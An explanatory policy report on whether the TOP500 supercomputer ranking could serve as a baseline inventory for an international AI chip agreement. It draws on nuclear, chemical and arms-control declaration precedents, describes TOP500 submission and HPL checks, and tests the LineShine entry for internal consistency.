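# The TOP500 List as a Registry of Large Computing Systems

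## What the TOP500 is and why it might serve as a starting inventory

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers among those whose owner or supplier has voluntarily submitted a result on a common speed test. It has appeared twice a year since 1993, in June at the ISC conference in Germany and in November at the SC conference in the United States. Prometeus GmbH, a German company that runs computing conferences, operates the list, according to the TOP500's call for entries. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, collects the results. Governments that wanted to limit the world's supply of AI chips would need to know at the outset which large computers already exist. The TOP500 is the best-known public list they could start from for the machines that scientists use.

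The TOP500 grew out of yearly figures on how many supercomputers each manufacturer had installed, which Hans Meuer, director of the computing centre at the University of Mannheim, published from 1986. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes how this count worked while "supercomputer" meant a vector machine (one that applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers at once) from a handful of firms such as Cray and NEC. By the end of the 1980s, manufacturers were also selling smaller vector machines and computers that combined large numbers of simpler processors, and a count that treated them all alike no longer gave a useful picture of the market.

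In 1993 Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier gave up on defining a supercomputer and decided to list the fastest machines of the day. They chose 500 because they knew of at least several hundred vector supercomputers and were fairly sure there were fewer than a thousand. They also required a measured result, to keep out machines that did not work. A CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 1,024 processors and a speed of 59.7 billion operations a second, took first place that June, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Strohmaier thought he would do this only once, but five months later the two men repeated the exercise to see how much had changed. This time he built a database that could follow a machine from one edition to the next, in case they wanted to carry on.

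### What the ranking measures

The speed test is HPL (High Performance LINPACK), which times a computer while it solves one very large dense system of linear equations. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic and let each site choose the problem size that best suits its machine.

The two most important figures in each entry are Rmax and Rpeak. Rmax is the best speed the machine reached on HPL, and it determines the machine's rank. Rpeak is the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as calculated on paper by multiplying the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications the processors can complete in each clock cycle by the clock rate. Both figures count floating-point operations per second, or flops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion flops, and an exaflop is a million trillion. In TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine ranks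 first with an Rmax of 2,198 petaflops, ahead of El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 1,809. If the list were ranked by Rpeak, El Capitan would be ahead, with 2,821 petaflops to LineShine's 2,736.

Much of the difficulty in using the list for AI policy comes from its reliance on 64-bit arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow greater precision. The 64-bit format, FP64, carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, FP16 about three, and FP8 roughly one. Much scientific simulation needs FP64 because a model of the climate or of a jet engine moves forward in many small steps, and each step's rounding error carries into the next. Training and running AI models also takes enormous numbers of multiplications, but the models tolerate coarse rounding, so their developers mostly work in 16 bits or fewer and get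 far more operations per second from the same silicon. An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor with circuits for fast low-precision arithmetic on matrices.

How much faster a computer runs in low precision depends on its chips. The companion benchmark HPL-MxP uses the same kind of problem as HPL but does most of the work in low precision and then refines the answer. According to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP, about nine times its HPL speed. LineShine, which ranks first on the TOP500 and has only general-purpose processors, ranks fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its HPL speed.

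The relevant measure for a chip agreement is AI throughput, meaning a machine's peak speed in the low-precision formats used for AI, excluding the gain some chips get from skipping zeros (sparsity). A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the throughput of a single H100, which is about 990 trillion FP16 operations a second. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing power now deployed worldwide equals more than 15 million H100s. That is roughly 15,000 exaflops in FP16. The TOP500's own total is in FP64, so comparing the two requires converting one of them first.

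### Why a cap on AI chips would need a baseline

A treaty limiting how many AI chips the world's factories may produce, or how many each party may hold, would also affect research computers, because so many of them use the same hardware. This would be true even if none of the negotiators were worried about research computers. NVIDIA counted its own graphics processors in 238 of the 500 systems on the June 2026 list. Those processors vary considerably in age and power, and a treaty might exempt the weaker ones, but many of the rest would be chips that a cap is meant to cover.

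The parties would then have to decide what happens to these machines. To do so, they would probably need a baseline declaration, an inventory that each party provides when the agreement starts so that the others can measure later changes against it. Letting a weather service keep its existing computer requires a record that it had one. Replacement requires a more detailed record. Supercomputers age quickly, and a laboratory will soon ask to replace its old chips with new ones. If the rule is like for like, the record must give the old machine's size in a specified unit, since the same number of newer chips may have several times the throughput. A request to enlarge a machine by a tenth requires the same information.

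The baseline also helps inspectors detect cheating. Suppose that three years into an agreement, they find a hall with 20,000 AI chips at a research institute. If the institute's government declared the hall at the start, it has nothing to explain. If the government submitted an inventory that omits the hall, the chips are either new or were hidden, and the government has to explain which. If there was no inventory, the government can reply that the machine was always there.

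An inventory drawn up for the occasion has an obvious weakness, which is that the parties know what it is for. Where existing machines earn an exemption or a right of replacement, a government gains by declaring too much, and where they count against a quota it gains by declaring too little. A public record that predates the negotiations doesn't have that particular problem, since nobody who submitted an HPL result in 2019 was thinking about a chip quota. This is probably the best reason to look at the TOP500 at all. (Its entrants had other motives, prestige among them, and some sites had reasons to stay off it.)

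The TOP500's creators intended it for statistics, not arms control. In *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites*, the report that accompanied the first edition, Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier (1993) gave their aim as "a better basis for statistics on high-performance computers". The project's current stated purpose is to track and detect trends. In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues added that neither the list nor its benchmark was ever meant to guide decisions on buying or designing computers, uses much closer to the list's purpose than arms control.

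The list's statistical purpose makes it harder to use as a registry. The cut-off is a rank, so the speed needed to qualify rises with every edition, and a machine can drop out while still in use. To keep the market statistics representative, the compilers also limit how much of a vendor's total may come from systems at the vendor's own sites, so they may leave out computers they know exist. The list also tolerates more measurement error than a registry could. Responding to criticism that HPL overstates machines' performance, Strohmaier and colleagues argued that a more balanced benchmark might bring the figures closer to real applications by a factor of two, but would hardly affect the long-term trends. They are right about trends, since speeds once grew a thousandfold in eleven years. But if a treaty limited a laboratory's computing power, a factor of two could determine whether the laboratory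 kept a whole machine or had to give up half of it.

### The list of November 2026

The 68th edition came out in Chicago on 16 November 2026. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, kept the first place it had taken in June, with 2.198 exaflops. That is about 37 million times the speed of the CM-5 that led the first list. TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems:

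| Rank | Machine | Site | Main processor | Rmax (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | LX2 | 2,198 | 2,736 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 2,821 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD MI250X | 1,353 | 2,056 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | Intel GPU Max | 1,012 | 1,980 |
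| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Forschungszentrum Jülich, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | 1,000 | 1,226 |
| 6 | HPC7 | Eni, Italy | AMD MI300A | 572 | 861 |
| 7 | Eagle | Microsoft Azure, US | NVIDIA H100 | 561 | 847 |
| 8 | HPC6 | Eni, Italy | AMD MI250X | 478 | 607 |
| 9 | Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | Fujitsu A64FX | 442 | 537 |
| 10 | Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | NVIDIA GH200 | 435 | 575 |

Seven of the top ten systems belong to public research centres. Two belong to the energy company Eni and would still count as scientific machines if the term includes engineering. The other, Eagle, is part of Microsoft's commercial cloud. Anyone turning the list into an inventory of scientific computers therefore has to start separating scientific machines from others within the first seven entries.

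ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) puts the combined speed of all 500 systems at 19.57 exaflops, 4.4 percent more than in June. The ten systems in the table supply half of that. Only 27 systems exceed 100 petaflops. The slowest runs at 2.857 petaflops, up from 2.662 in June, which makes LineShine some 770 times as fast. This concentration is somewhat helpful for an inventory, because checking a few dozen sites thoroughly would cover most of the listed FP64 speed. The many smaller systems could still matter if a treaty counted chips in small lots.

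Accelerators are add-on processors, including AI chips, that do the bulk of the arithmetic in most modern supercomputers. On the list, 291 systems (58.2 percent) use them, up from 275 in June. The United States has 163 entries and China has 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

Only 27 systems are new, the fewest in the list's history. The Next Platform (2025) had counted 45 a year earlier, and until about 2012 the average was around 190 per edition. The compilers attribute the drop to new hardware going into AI clusters instead. The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hangang, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops. A registrar would have less to update because nearly 95 percent of the entries carry over from June, but the list now includes little of the computing hardware being built worldwide.

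### What the list has going for it

No other public record of large computers covers so many machines for so long in a single unit. The TOP500 has used one benchmark for 33 years, and Berkeley Lab, where Strohmaier went on to work, points to the value of having the same measurement for all the thousands of systems that ever made the list. The old editions are also useful to a registrar because they list computers that have since fallen below the cut-off but may well still be running. TOP500's *November 2026* (2026) links to every earlier edition back to June 1993, so a registrar can still find the site and processor count of a computer that dropped off two years ago.

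TOP500 entries record each system's manufacturer and model, customer, location and country, year of installation or last major upgrade, field of application, and number of processor cores, along with Rmax and Rpeak. An inspector could work out from these details, but not from aggregate figures on national computing capacity, which building to visit and roughly what hardware should be there.

Each system also has its own page on the project's website, under a number that stays the same from one edition to the next. Sites rename and upgrade their computers, and suppliers sell the same model to several customers, so a fixed number helps a registrar tell whether two entries are the same machine. The data are free, and TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* invites readers to build their own sublists and statistics from the database, so every party to an agreement, and any outsider who distrusts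 them all, could start from the same file.

None of this guarantees that an entry is accurate. The compilers acknowledge that errors are bound to exist, and most of what they publish comes from the machines' owners and sellers, so the first question is whether a listed computer exists as described. The second is whether the list is complete. The Next Platform noted in 2025 that clusters at China's national laboratories and at the University of Illinois stayed off it by choice, and some centres that do classified work forbid publication. The third question, which would remain even if the list were accurate and complete, is whether a ranking by 64-bit speed measures the right thing for an agreement about chips used mainly for calculations in 16 bits or fewer.

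## What a baseline declaration has to contain

How well the TOP500 could serve as a starting inventory depends on what the parties to an agreement would need that inventory to contain. Governments have drawn up such inventories under the safeguards on nuclear material, the ban on chemical weapons, and the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear missiles and bombers.

### Nuclear material

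The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their agreements with the agency follow a model text from the early 1970s, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online. The model requires each government to send an initial report on all the nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control elsewhere, whether a ministry or a private company owns it. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and must describe the situation on the last day of that month. A common date prevents a simple error, or form of cheating, in which two sites each assume that the other has counted a shipment.

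From this report the IAEA builds a single inventory for the country. The government then reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. From time to time the operators also measure what they actually have, and the accounts have to balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a site opened the year with 8,000 AI chips, received 500 and sent away 300, inspectors should find 8,200. If they find 8,150, the operator has to account for the missing 50. Plants that process nuclear material in bulk do the same calculation, but their recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. Chips come in whole units, so a discrepancy should be more revealing. The TOP500 can't support this check because its entries don't record deliveries or removals.

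The government also describes each facility's purpose, nominal capacity, location and layout, and reports relevant modifications in advance. IAEA inspectors make ad hoc visits to verify the initial report. In routine inspections, they then compare later reports with the operator's records and the material itself. If the IAEA considers the government's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection.

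A government may ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of nuclear material, but the limit applies to the whole country. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is one kilogram in total. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so two kilograms at 50 percent would use up the allowance. H100-equivalents similarly convert different chips to a single unit.

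### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires declarations to cover more history. Article III gives each state 30 days from the date the convention takes effect for it to submit its declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A state must first declare whether it has any chemical weapons, even if it has none, and a state that fails to declare is in breach. The TOP500 has no such requirement, so a country with no entries may have no fast computers, or its sites may not have submitted any.

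A state that has weapons must give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also report weapons on its territory that belong to another state. Foreign ownership is common in cloud computing, so an AI agreement would probably need a similar rule. Without one, a machine in one country that belongs to a company in another could be left out of both countries' declarations.

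The convention also covers transfers of weapons and production equipment since 1 January 1946, former factories, and laboratories built mainly to develop such weapons. Because old records might be missing, a state may declare what it still knows about weapons transfers before 1970 and explain the gaps. A chip agreement might need a similar allowance for hardware that changed hands before anyone counted it.

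OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, requires a state to give the name and geographical coordinates of each storage site, a diagram showing its boundary and bunkers, and the type, size and number of each kind of munition. By the time it declares, the state must also have stopped moving weapons out of its storage sites, except to destroy them. Inspectors follow promptly and put seals on the stores where necessary, so that they can tell if anyone removes stock during the count. A computing baseline would need a similar freeze, since a few trucks could move several thousand AI chips between two visits.

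After the baseline declaration, the state files a destruction plan at least 60 days before each annual period and, within 60 days after the period ends, reports what it destroyed.

### Missiles and bombers

The United States signed START I with the Soviet Union in 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. New START expired in February 2026. That left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). The data exchanges under these treaties are still the closest precedent for a register of AI machines, because they tracked individual objects at named sites.

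START I gave each side 30 days to supply data that were current on the day the treaty entered into force. After that, according to FAS's *Protocol on Notifications*, each side had to send a full update every six months, report individual changes within five days, and set out by 1 February the changes it planned for that year. It also had to give 30 days' notice of a new facility and 90 days' notice before the first missile left a new factory.

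The TOP500 also appears every six months, but it has no equivalent of the five-day rule. A site could install a machine just after the November deadline, run it all winter and dismantle it in May, and the machine would never have qualified for an edition.

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed 45 days for the first data exchange. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) gives the deadline as 22 March. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, available as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, the data had to include a unique identifier for every missile and heavy bomber, whereas START I had required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers.

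Some of New START's bookkeeping rules would work well for computers. The parties listed a bomber both at its home base and at the airfield where it was, but counted it only at its home base. Chips on loan or away for repair could follow the same rule. The parties also used one mark for items they did not have and another for information they would supply later, which avoided ambiguous blanks.

According to the analysis, including data in the first exchange did not mean that the other party agreed with it, and each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, START I inspectors could confirm the declared numbers and types of items at a site, and that the site held no other items of the kinds they had come to inspect.

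### Correctness and completeness

An inspector who finds the declared number of missiles at a declared base has shown that this part of the declaration is correct. The declaration is still incomplete if the state has more missiles at a base it did not declare. The IAEA uses both terms, correctness and completeness, for nuclear declarations.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the declaration provides a list of places to visit. Suppose a government declares 200 machines and has misdescribed 20 of them. If inspectors pick 20 of the 200 at random, they have about an 89 percent chance of visiting at least one misdescribed machine. They can't make a similar calculation for machines that the government left out, because they have no list of those to sample from, and they would learn very little about them even if every declared site matched its description.

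This problem forced the IAEA to change its methods in the 1990s. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The model agreement was partly to blame, because it limited routine inspectors to agreed points and the records once the government and the agency had settled the details for each facility.

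In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines. The best result a state can now get is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Even this conclusion rests on the agency evaluating everything it knows and finding no sign of anything undeclared, and the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot be absolutely certain.

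Baker's review of the record is fairly encouraging. In each branch of nuclear arms control, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure and has detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. But the sample is small, and it would not include a failure that nobody noticed. Nuclear inspectors also relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. A chip agreement would probably need the same help, even if its declaration forms were good.

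### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

All these declarations are compulsory for the treaty's parties. The TOP500 is voluntary, like the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991. Each year the UN invites governments to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. They may add information on their own holdings, and a government with no transfers can file a nil report. Inspectors do not check any of these reports.

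More than 120 governments took part in the best years, at the start of the 2000s, but in many later years only about half that number or fewer did. China reported at first, but stopped in the late 1990s after the United States included arms exports to Taiwan in its own report. The dispute was over Taiwan's status rather than the accuracy of the figures, and China resumed reporting in 2007.

A voluntary register can therefore lose one of its most important participants for most of a decade over an issue that has little to do with what it records. China kept buying weapons in those years, and some of its purchases could still become known because the UN collects reports from sellers as well as buyers. The TOP500 has no such second report, so anyone trying to reconstruct an absent country's machines has to use other sources, such as chip sales.

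Governments file the Register's reports, so a gap usually reflects a government's decision or neglect. TOP500 entries come from computing sites and their suppliers, so a missing machine may reflect state policy, a company's secrecy, or an administrator's decision to use the computer for other work instead of running the benchmark. Falling participation is also easier to see in the Register, because anyone can count the reports, while the TOP500 always has 500 entries, however many eligible machines are not submitted.

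### What proposals for AI agreements would have states declare

Baker's study also draws on the nuclear experience to sketch a system of accounts for the most advanced AI chips. States would declare each chip's existence, location, specifications, and unique identifier. Location is probably not the hardest field to obtain. Governments may object that the locations of data centres are sensitive, but Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

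*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement under American and Chinese leadership. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The agreement would cover any cluster of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about two standard eight-chip servers.

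A closely related draft treaty is on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and its notes explain where the number comes from. The calculation assumes that the chips work in FP8, which doubles an H100's FP16 speed, and that they reach half their peak:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At this rate, a cluster takes 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster just below the threshold could therefore do some training that requires approval, but prohibited training would be impractical.

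The other reasons concern cost and detection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. According to the notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether this holds for 1,000 chips, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The notes therefore suggest that owners could declare and centralise sites in stages, starting with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, followed by those above 10,000 in the next 30. The notes include the caveat that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

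The 16-chip threshold has a weaker basis than its nuclear counterparts. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The threshold also applies to each cluster separately, so a country could in principle contain any number of undeclared clusters of 15 chips. The draft treaty partly addresses this by saying that governments should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A national ceiling on exempt chips, like the one for nuclear material, looks like a better solution.

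16 H100-equivalents is a low threshold for scientific computing. Even the slowest machine on the November 2026 list is as fast on HPL as several dozen H100s, so a university could easily own a cluster that it would have to declare but that is too slow for the list. The draft treaty also calls on parties to avoid housing AI chips with other chips, although the notes say this isn't strictly necessary. Some scientific machines could not comply. El Capitan's MI300A, for example, combines general-purpose and accelerator circuits in a single package.

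### What a TOP500 entry supplies

The table compares the fields that these precedents and proposals suggest with the information in a TOP500 entry. Owner and operator are separate fields because a company may run a machine that belongs to someone else, perhaps abroad. The network is included because the 16-chip threshold applies to connected chips. TOP500 accepts only systems installed by the deadline, so the list contains no planned systems.

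A registrar could fill some of the gaps more easily than others. Outsiders can often work out the number of chips and their AI throughput from the model of computer. Only the owner, operator or supplier can provide serial numbers, and nobody outside the organisation is likely to know its plans.

| Field in the declaration | Purpose | In a TOP500 entry? | What the entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Shows who answers for the machine | Partly | The customer, who may be leasing it |
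| Operator | Tells inspectors whom to contact | Fully, in most cases | The customer's name |
| Site | Leads inspectors to the right building | Partly | Location and country, but no coordinates or site diagram |
| Chip type and count | Allows a physical count | Partly | The computer's model and number of cores, often without a chip count |
| Serial numbers | Distinguish one chip from another | Not at all | – |
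| AI throughput | Measures the machine against a cap | Not at all | Speeds in FP64 only |
| Network | Shows which chips form one cluster | Partly | Usually the type of connection, but not its layout |
| Use | Separates science from commercial AI | Partly | Type of customer and broad field of application |
| Date | Shows whether the machine predates the agreement | Partly | Year of installation or last major upgrade |
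| Planned changes | Lets inspectors expect new or retired chips | Not at all | – |

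## How an entry is submitted, checked and tested for plausibility

The submitter supplies nearly everything in a TOP500 entry, and the compilers have only about two weeks to check it. For the November 2026 edition, published on 16 November, TOP500 accepted new systems until 24 October and new HPL results until 1 November. The machine also had to be in place by 1 November. The June edition left less time, with a final deadline of 12 June and publication on 23 June. An older version of the rules, TOP500's *Submit Results*, gives different deadlines, 16 May and 25 October, so a registrar using an edition as proof that a machine existed by a certain date needs that year's rules.

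### The rules for submitting

The rules do not specify who may submit an entry, and anyone can open an account on the project's website and fill in the form. The form has fields for the details that appear in the published entry and for the machine's main memory, but the June 2026 data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) has no field for memory. Publishing that figure would make a wrong entry easier to spot, because memory limits the size of problem that a machine can solve.

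Submitters agree that the information they provide is correct, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. This is a weak assurance by the standards of arms control, because a sales manager who unknowingly passes on a customer's mistake has not broken the agreement, and the only penalty in the terms is removal from the list.

TOP500 and its operator, Prometeus, decide at their own discretion whether to include a system and where to rank it. They may later remove it without giving notice or a reason, and submitters accept that no court will review the decision. These terms are reasonable for a private ranking, but if an entry gave a laboratory the right under a treaty to replace its computer, the laboratory's government would want a way to appeal.

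The compilers accept only general-purpose systems, meaning ones that can solve a range of scientific problems. They exclude any machine assembled just to run HPL or mainly to rank highly, and they expect a listed system to remain in use for an extended period. This is one of the more helpful rules for a registrar, since it should keep out racks that a manufacturer wires together for a week and then ships to different customers.

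Machines at a manufacturer's own sites may account for at most 5 percent of its total listed performance, with rounding in its favour. A company with 1,000 petaflops on the list could therefore have 50 petaflops at its own sites. The compilers do not seem to apply this limit literally to cloud companies. The June 2026 file lists Microsoft Azure as both the manufacturer and the site of Eagle, and the cloud company Nebius as both for ISEG2, in 15th place.

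### How the compilers check

The compilers compare different sources of information and reserve the right to verify HPL results independently. They also take a random sample of the 500 systems and ask whoever submitted each sampled entry to put them in direct contact with the site, so that the site can confirm the details. The compilers say the aim is to learn about the quality of the whole list. The rules don't specify the sample size.

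A sample like this is good at finding careless errors but less good at finding deception, because the compilers reach the site through the party whose information they are checking. Even when the site confirms an entry, the compilers have only someone's word for it, whereas an IAEA inspector with the same list would visit the site to check.

The TOP500 project encourages outsiders to run the benchmark on their own machines and report discrepancies (*TOP500 Answers the Most Frequently Asked Questions*, R&D World, 2015). This works for computers that a manufacturer sells to many customers, but nobody outside Shenzhen has an LX2 processor on which to repeat LineShine's result.

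### How HPL works

HPL descends from Linpack, a software package of the 1970s. The 1979 Linpack users' guide had an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. LineShine solved a system of 37,647,359 equations in its HPL run.

To start a run, the site chooses the number of equations, n. The program fills an n-by-n matrix A and a column b with random numbers, then solves Ax = b for the n unknowns, x. The matrix is dense, meaning it has practically no zeros for the program to skip. Each number takes 8 bytes, so the matrix needs 8n² bytes of memory, spread across all the nodes (the separate computers that a network joins into one machine).

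Most of the work is LU factorisation, a systematic version of the elimination that schools teach for two or three equations. The program subtracts multiples of the first row from the rows below it until the rest of the first column is zero. It repeats this for each later column until only an upper triangle of numbers, U, is left. The multiples it used form a lower triangle, L. Before clearing each column, the program finds the largest remaining number in it and moves that row to the top, because dividing by a very small number would magnify rounding errors. The TOP500's rules require this step, called partial pivoting.

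When k rows and columns remain, the program does one multiplication and one subtraction for each of roughly k² numbers. Adding up 2k² for every k from 1 to n gives about ⅔n³ operations. Working out x from the two triangles takes only about 2n² more, which is negligible when n is in the millions. The reported speed is therefore

speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ time

The operation count in this formula is the same for every machine at a given n, so a method that needs fewer operations would give a speed that the hardware never reached. TOP500 bans fast matrix multiplication, such as Strassen's method, for this reason. It also bans solving the problem in low precision and then refining the answer, as well as emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integers, which matters mainly for newer AI chips.

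Finally, the program puts x back into the equations to see how far off it is. The run passes if

‖Ax − b‖ ÷ [ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n] < 16

where the double bars measure the size of a matrix or column, and ε is 2⁻⁵³, the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. In words, the error in the answer must be no larger than rounding can explain. The check is cheap. For LineShine it takes millions of times fewer operations than the factorisation.

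A correct solution x shows that the machine solved the problem, but not how long it took. The site reports the time by sending the program's output to Dongarra. The test therefore protects well against faulty hardware and bad programming, but does little to stop someone from editing the output file before sending it.

### What a passed run shows

If the output is honest, a passed run is good evidence that a certain amount of hardware worked together on one problem without a serious fault. Dividing ⅔n³ by the listed speed shows for how long. These figures come from the June 2026 data file:

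| Machine | n (millions) | Size of matrix (petabytes) | Implied length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 37.6 | 11.3 | 4 h 30 min |
| El Capitan | 24.8 | 4.9 | 1 h 33 min |
| Frontier | 24.8 | 4.9 | 2 h 6 min |
| Aurora | 28.8 | 6.6 | 4 h 22 min |
| JUPITER Booster | 22.5 | 4.1 | 2 h 7 min |
| Eagle | 11.8 | 1.1 | 33 min |
| Fugaku | 21.3 | 3.6 | 4 h 3 min |

The ratio of Rmax to Rpeak also gives some indication of a machine's network. JUPITER Booster and Fugaku reach about 82 percent of their theoretical peak. TOP500's *ZZ6* describes an anonymous system with ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet between its nodes that reached 48 percent. Ethernet of that speed is common in web hosting, so a low ratio is only a hint that the owner did not buy the machine for science.

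The run provides no evidence about who owns the machine, where it is or what it is used for the rest of the year. Even for a machine as fast as Eagle, the data file gives the town as "None". *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List* (Jones, 2018) found that 97 percent of the systems in that edition had no application area specified.

A run also doesn't show what else is at the site. The Next Platform worked out in 2018 that the system then in 105th place had 1,440 servers. The largest internet companies had as many as 100,000 in a single data centre. In a data centre of that size, an inspector could confirm every detail of such an entry without examining 98 percent of the hardware.

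### Testing the LineShine entry

A registrar can test an entry without visiting the machine by checking whether the entry's figures are consistent with one another and with other accounts of it. LineShine is a good entry to test this way because it has only one type of processor and had not appeared on the list before June 2026.

The published n is 37,647,359, so the matrix has about 1.417 × 10¹⁵ numbers and fills 11.3 petabytes. Solving the system takes about 3.56 × 10²² operations, which at 2.198 exaflops is 16,180 seconds, or 4.5 hours. The listed power is 42.2 megawatts, so the run would have used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. None of these figures is implausible. Aurora's run was almost as long, and Aurora draws nearly as much power.

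The entry's core count does not match the reported number of nodes. The entry lists 13,789,440 cores, and each LX2 processor has 304, which makes exactly 45,360 processors. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports two processors per node, which would make 22,680 nodes, but it gives the number of nodes as 20,480.

The listed Rpeak cannot independently confirm the core count, because it depends on that count. To the last published digit, it equals 13,789,440 cores × 1.55 billion cycles a second × 128 operations a cycle.

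Memory is a more independent test. According to Tom's Hardware, each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package and up to 256 gigabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory beside it. The table compares the two cases, assuming every processor has the full 256 gigabytes.

| | From the listed cores | From the press account |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 22,680 | 20,480 |
| Processors | 45,360 | 40,960 |
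| Cores | 13,789,440 | 12,451,840 |
| Theoretical peak (petaflops) | 2,736 | 2,470 |
| HPL result as share of peak | 80% | 89% |
| Fast memory (petabytes) | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| DDR5 memory (petabytes) | 11.61 | 10.49 |
| Total memory (petabytes) | 13.06 | 11.80 |
| Share of total memory that the matrix fills | 87% | 96% |
| Power per processor (watts) | 931 | 1,031 |

The matrix fits in both cases, but only barely with 20,480 nodes. It would no longer fit in the DDR5 alone, and only 4 percent of the total memory would be left for the operating system and the program's working space. Sites usually leave around a fifth free. (Manufacturers often count memory in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger. If that is the case here, the matrix fills 81 percent of the larger machine's memory and 90 percent of the smaller one's.) The speed is also more consistent with the larger machine. With 20,480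 nodes, the HPL result would be 89 percent of peak, higher than for any other system in the top ten. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts the official figure at about 80 percent, close to JUPITER Booster and Fugaku.

So 22,680 nodes is the more likely number, though the evidence doesn't rule out 20,480, which may describe an earlier stage of construction or leave out part of the machine. A registrar would ask the centre in Shenzhen how many nodes it had on the day of the run, how many took part, and how much memory each one has. The electricity meter readings for those four and a half hours would also help, as would the original HPL output, which records how the program divided the work among its processes.

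The difference is 2,200 nodes, or 4,400 processors. At LineShine's speed on HPL-MxP, they would supply about 770 petaflops, which is the peak speed of nearly 800 H100s. Under a treaty with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, that is too much to dismiss as a rounding error, and it justifies a letter asking about the difference.

Most sites choose an n that divides evenly into blocks, but LineShine's n is an odd number, one less than a multiple of 1,024. HPL stores the column b alongside the matrix, which brings the total width to a multiple of 1,024. The choice of n therefore looks like a sensible one by someone who knew the program.

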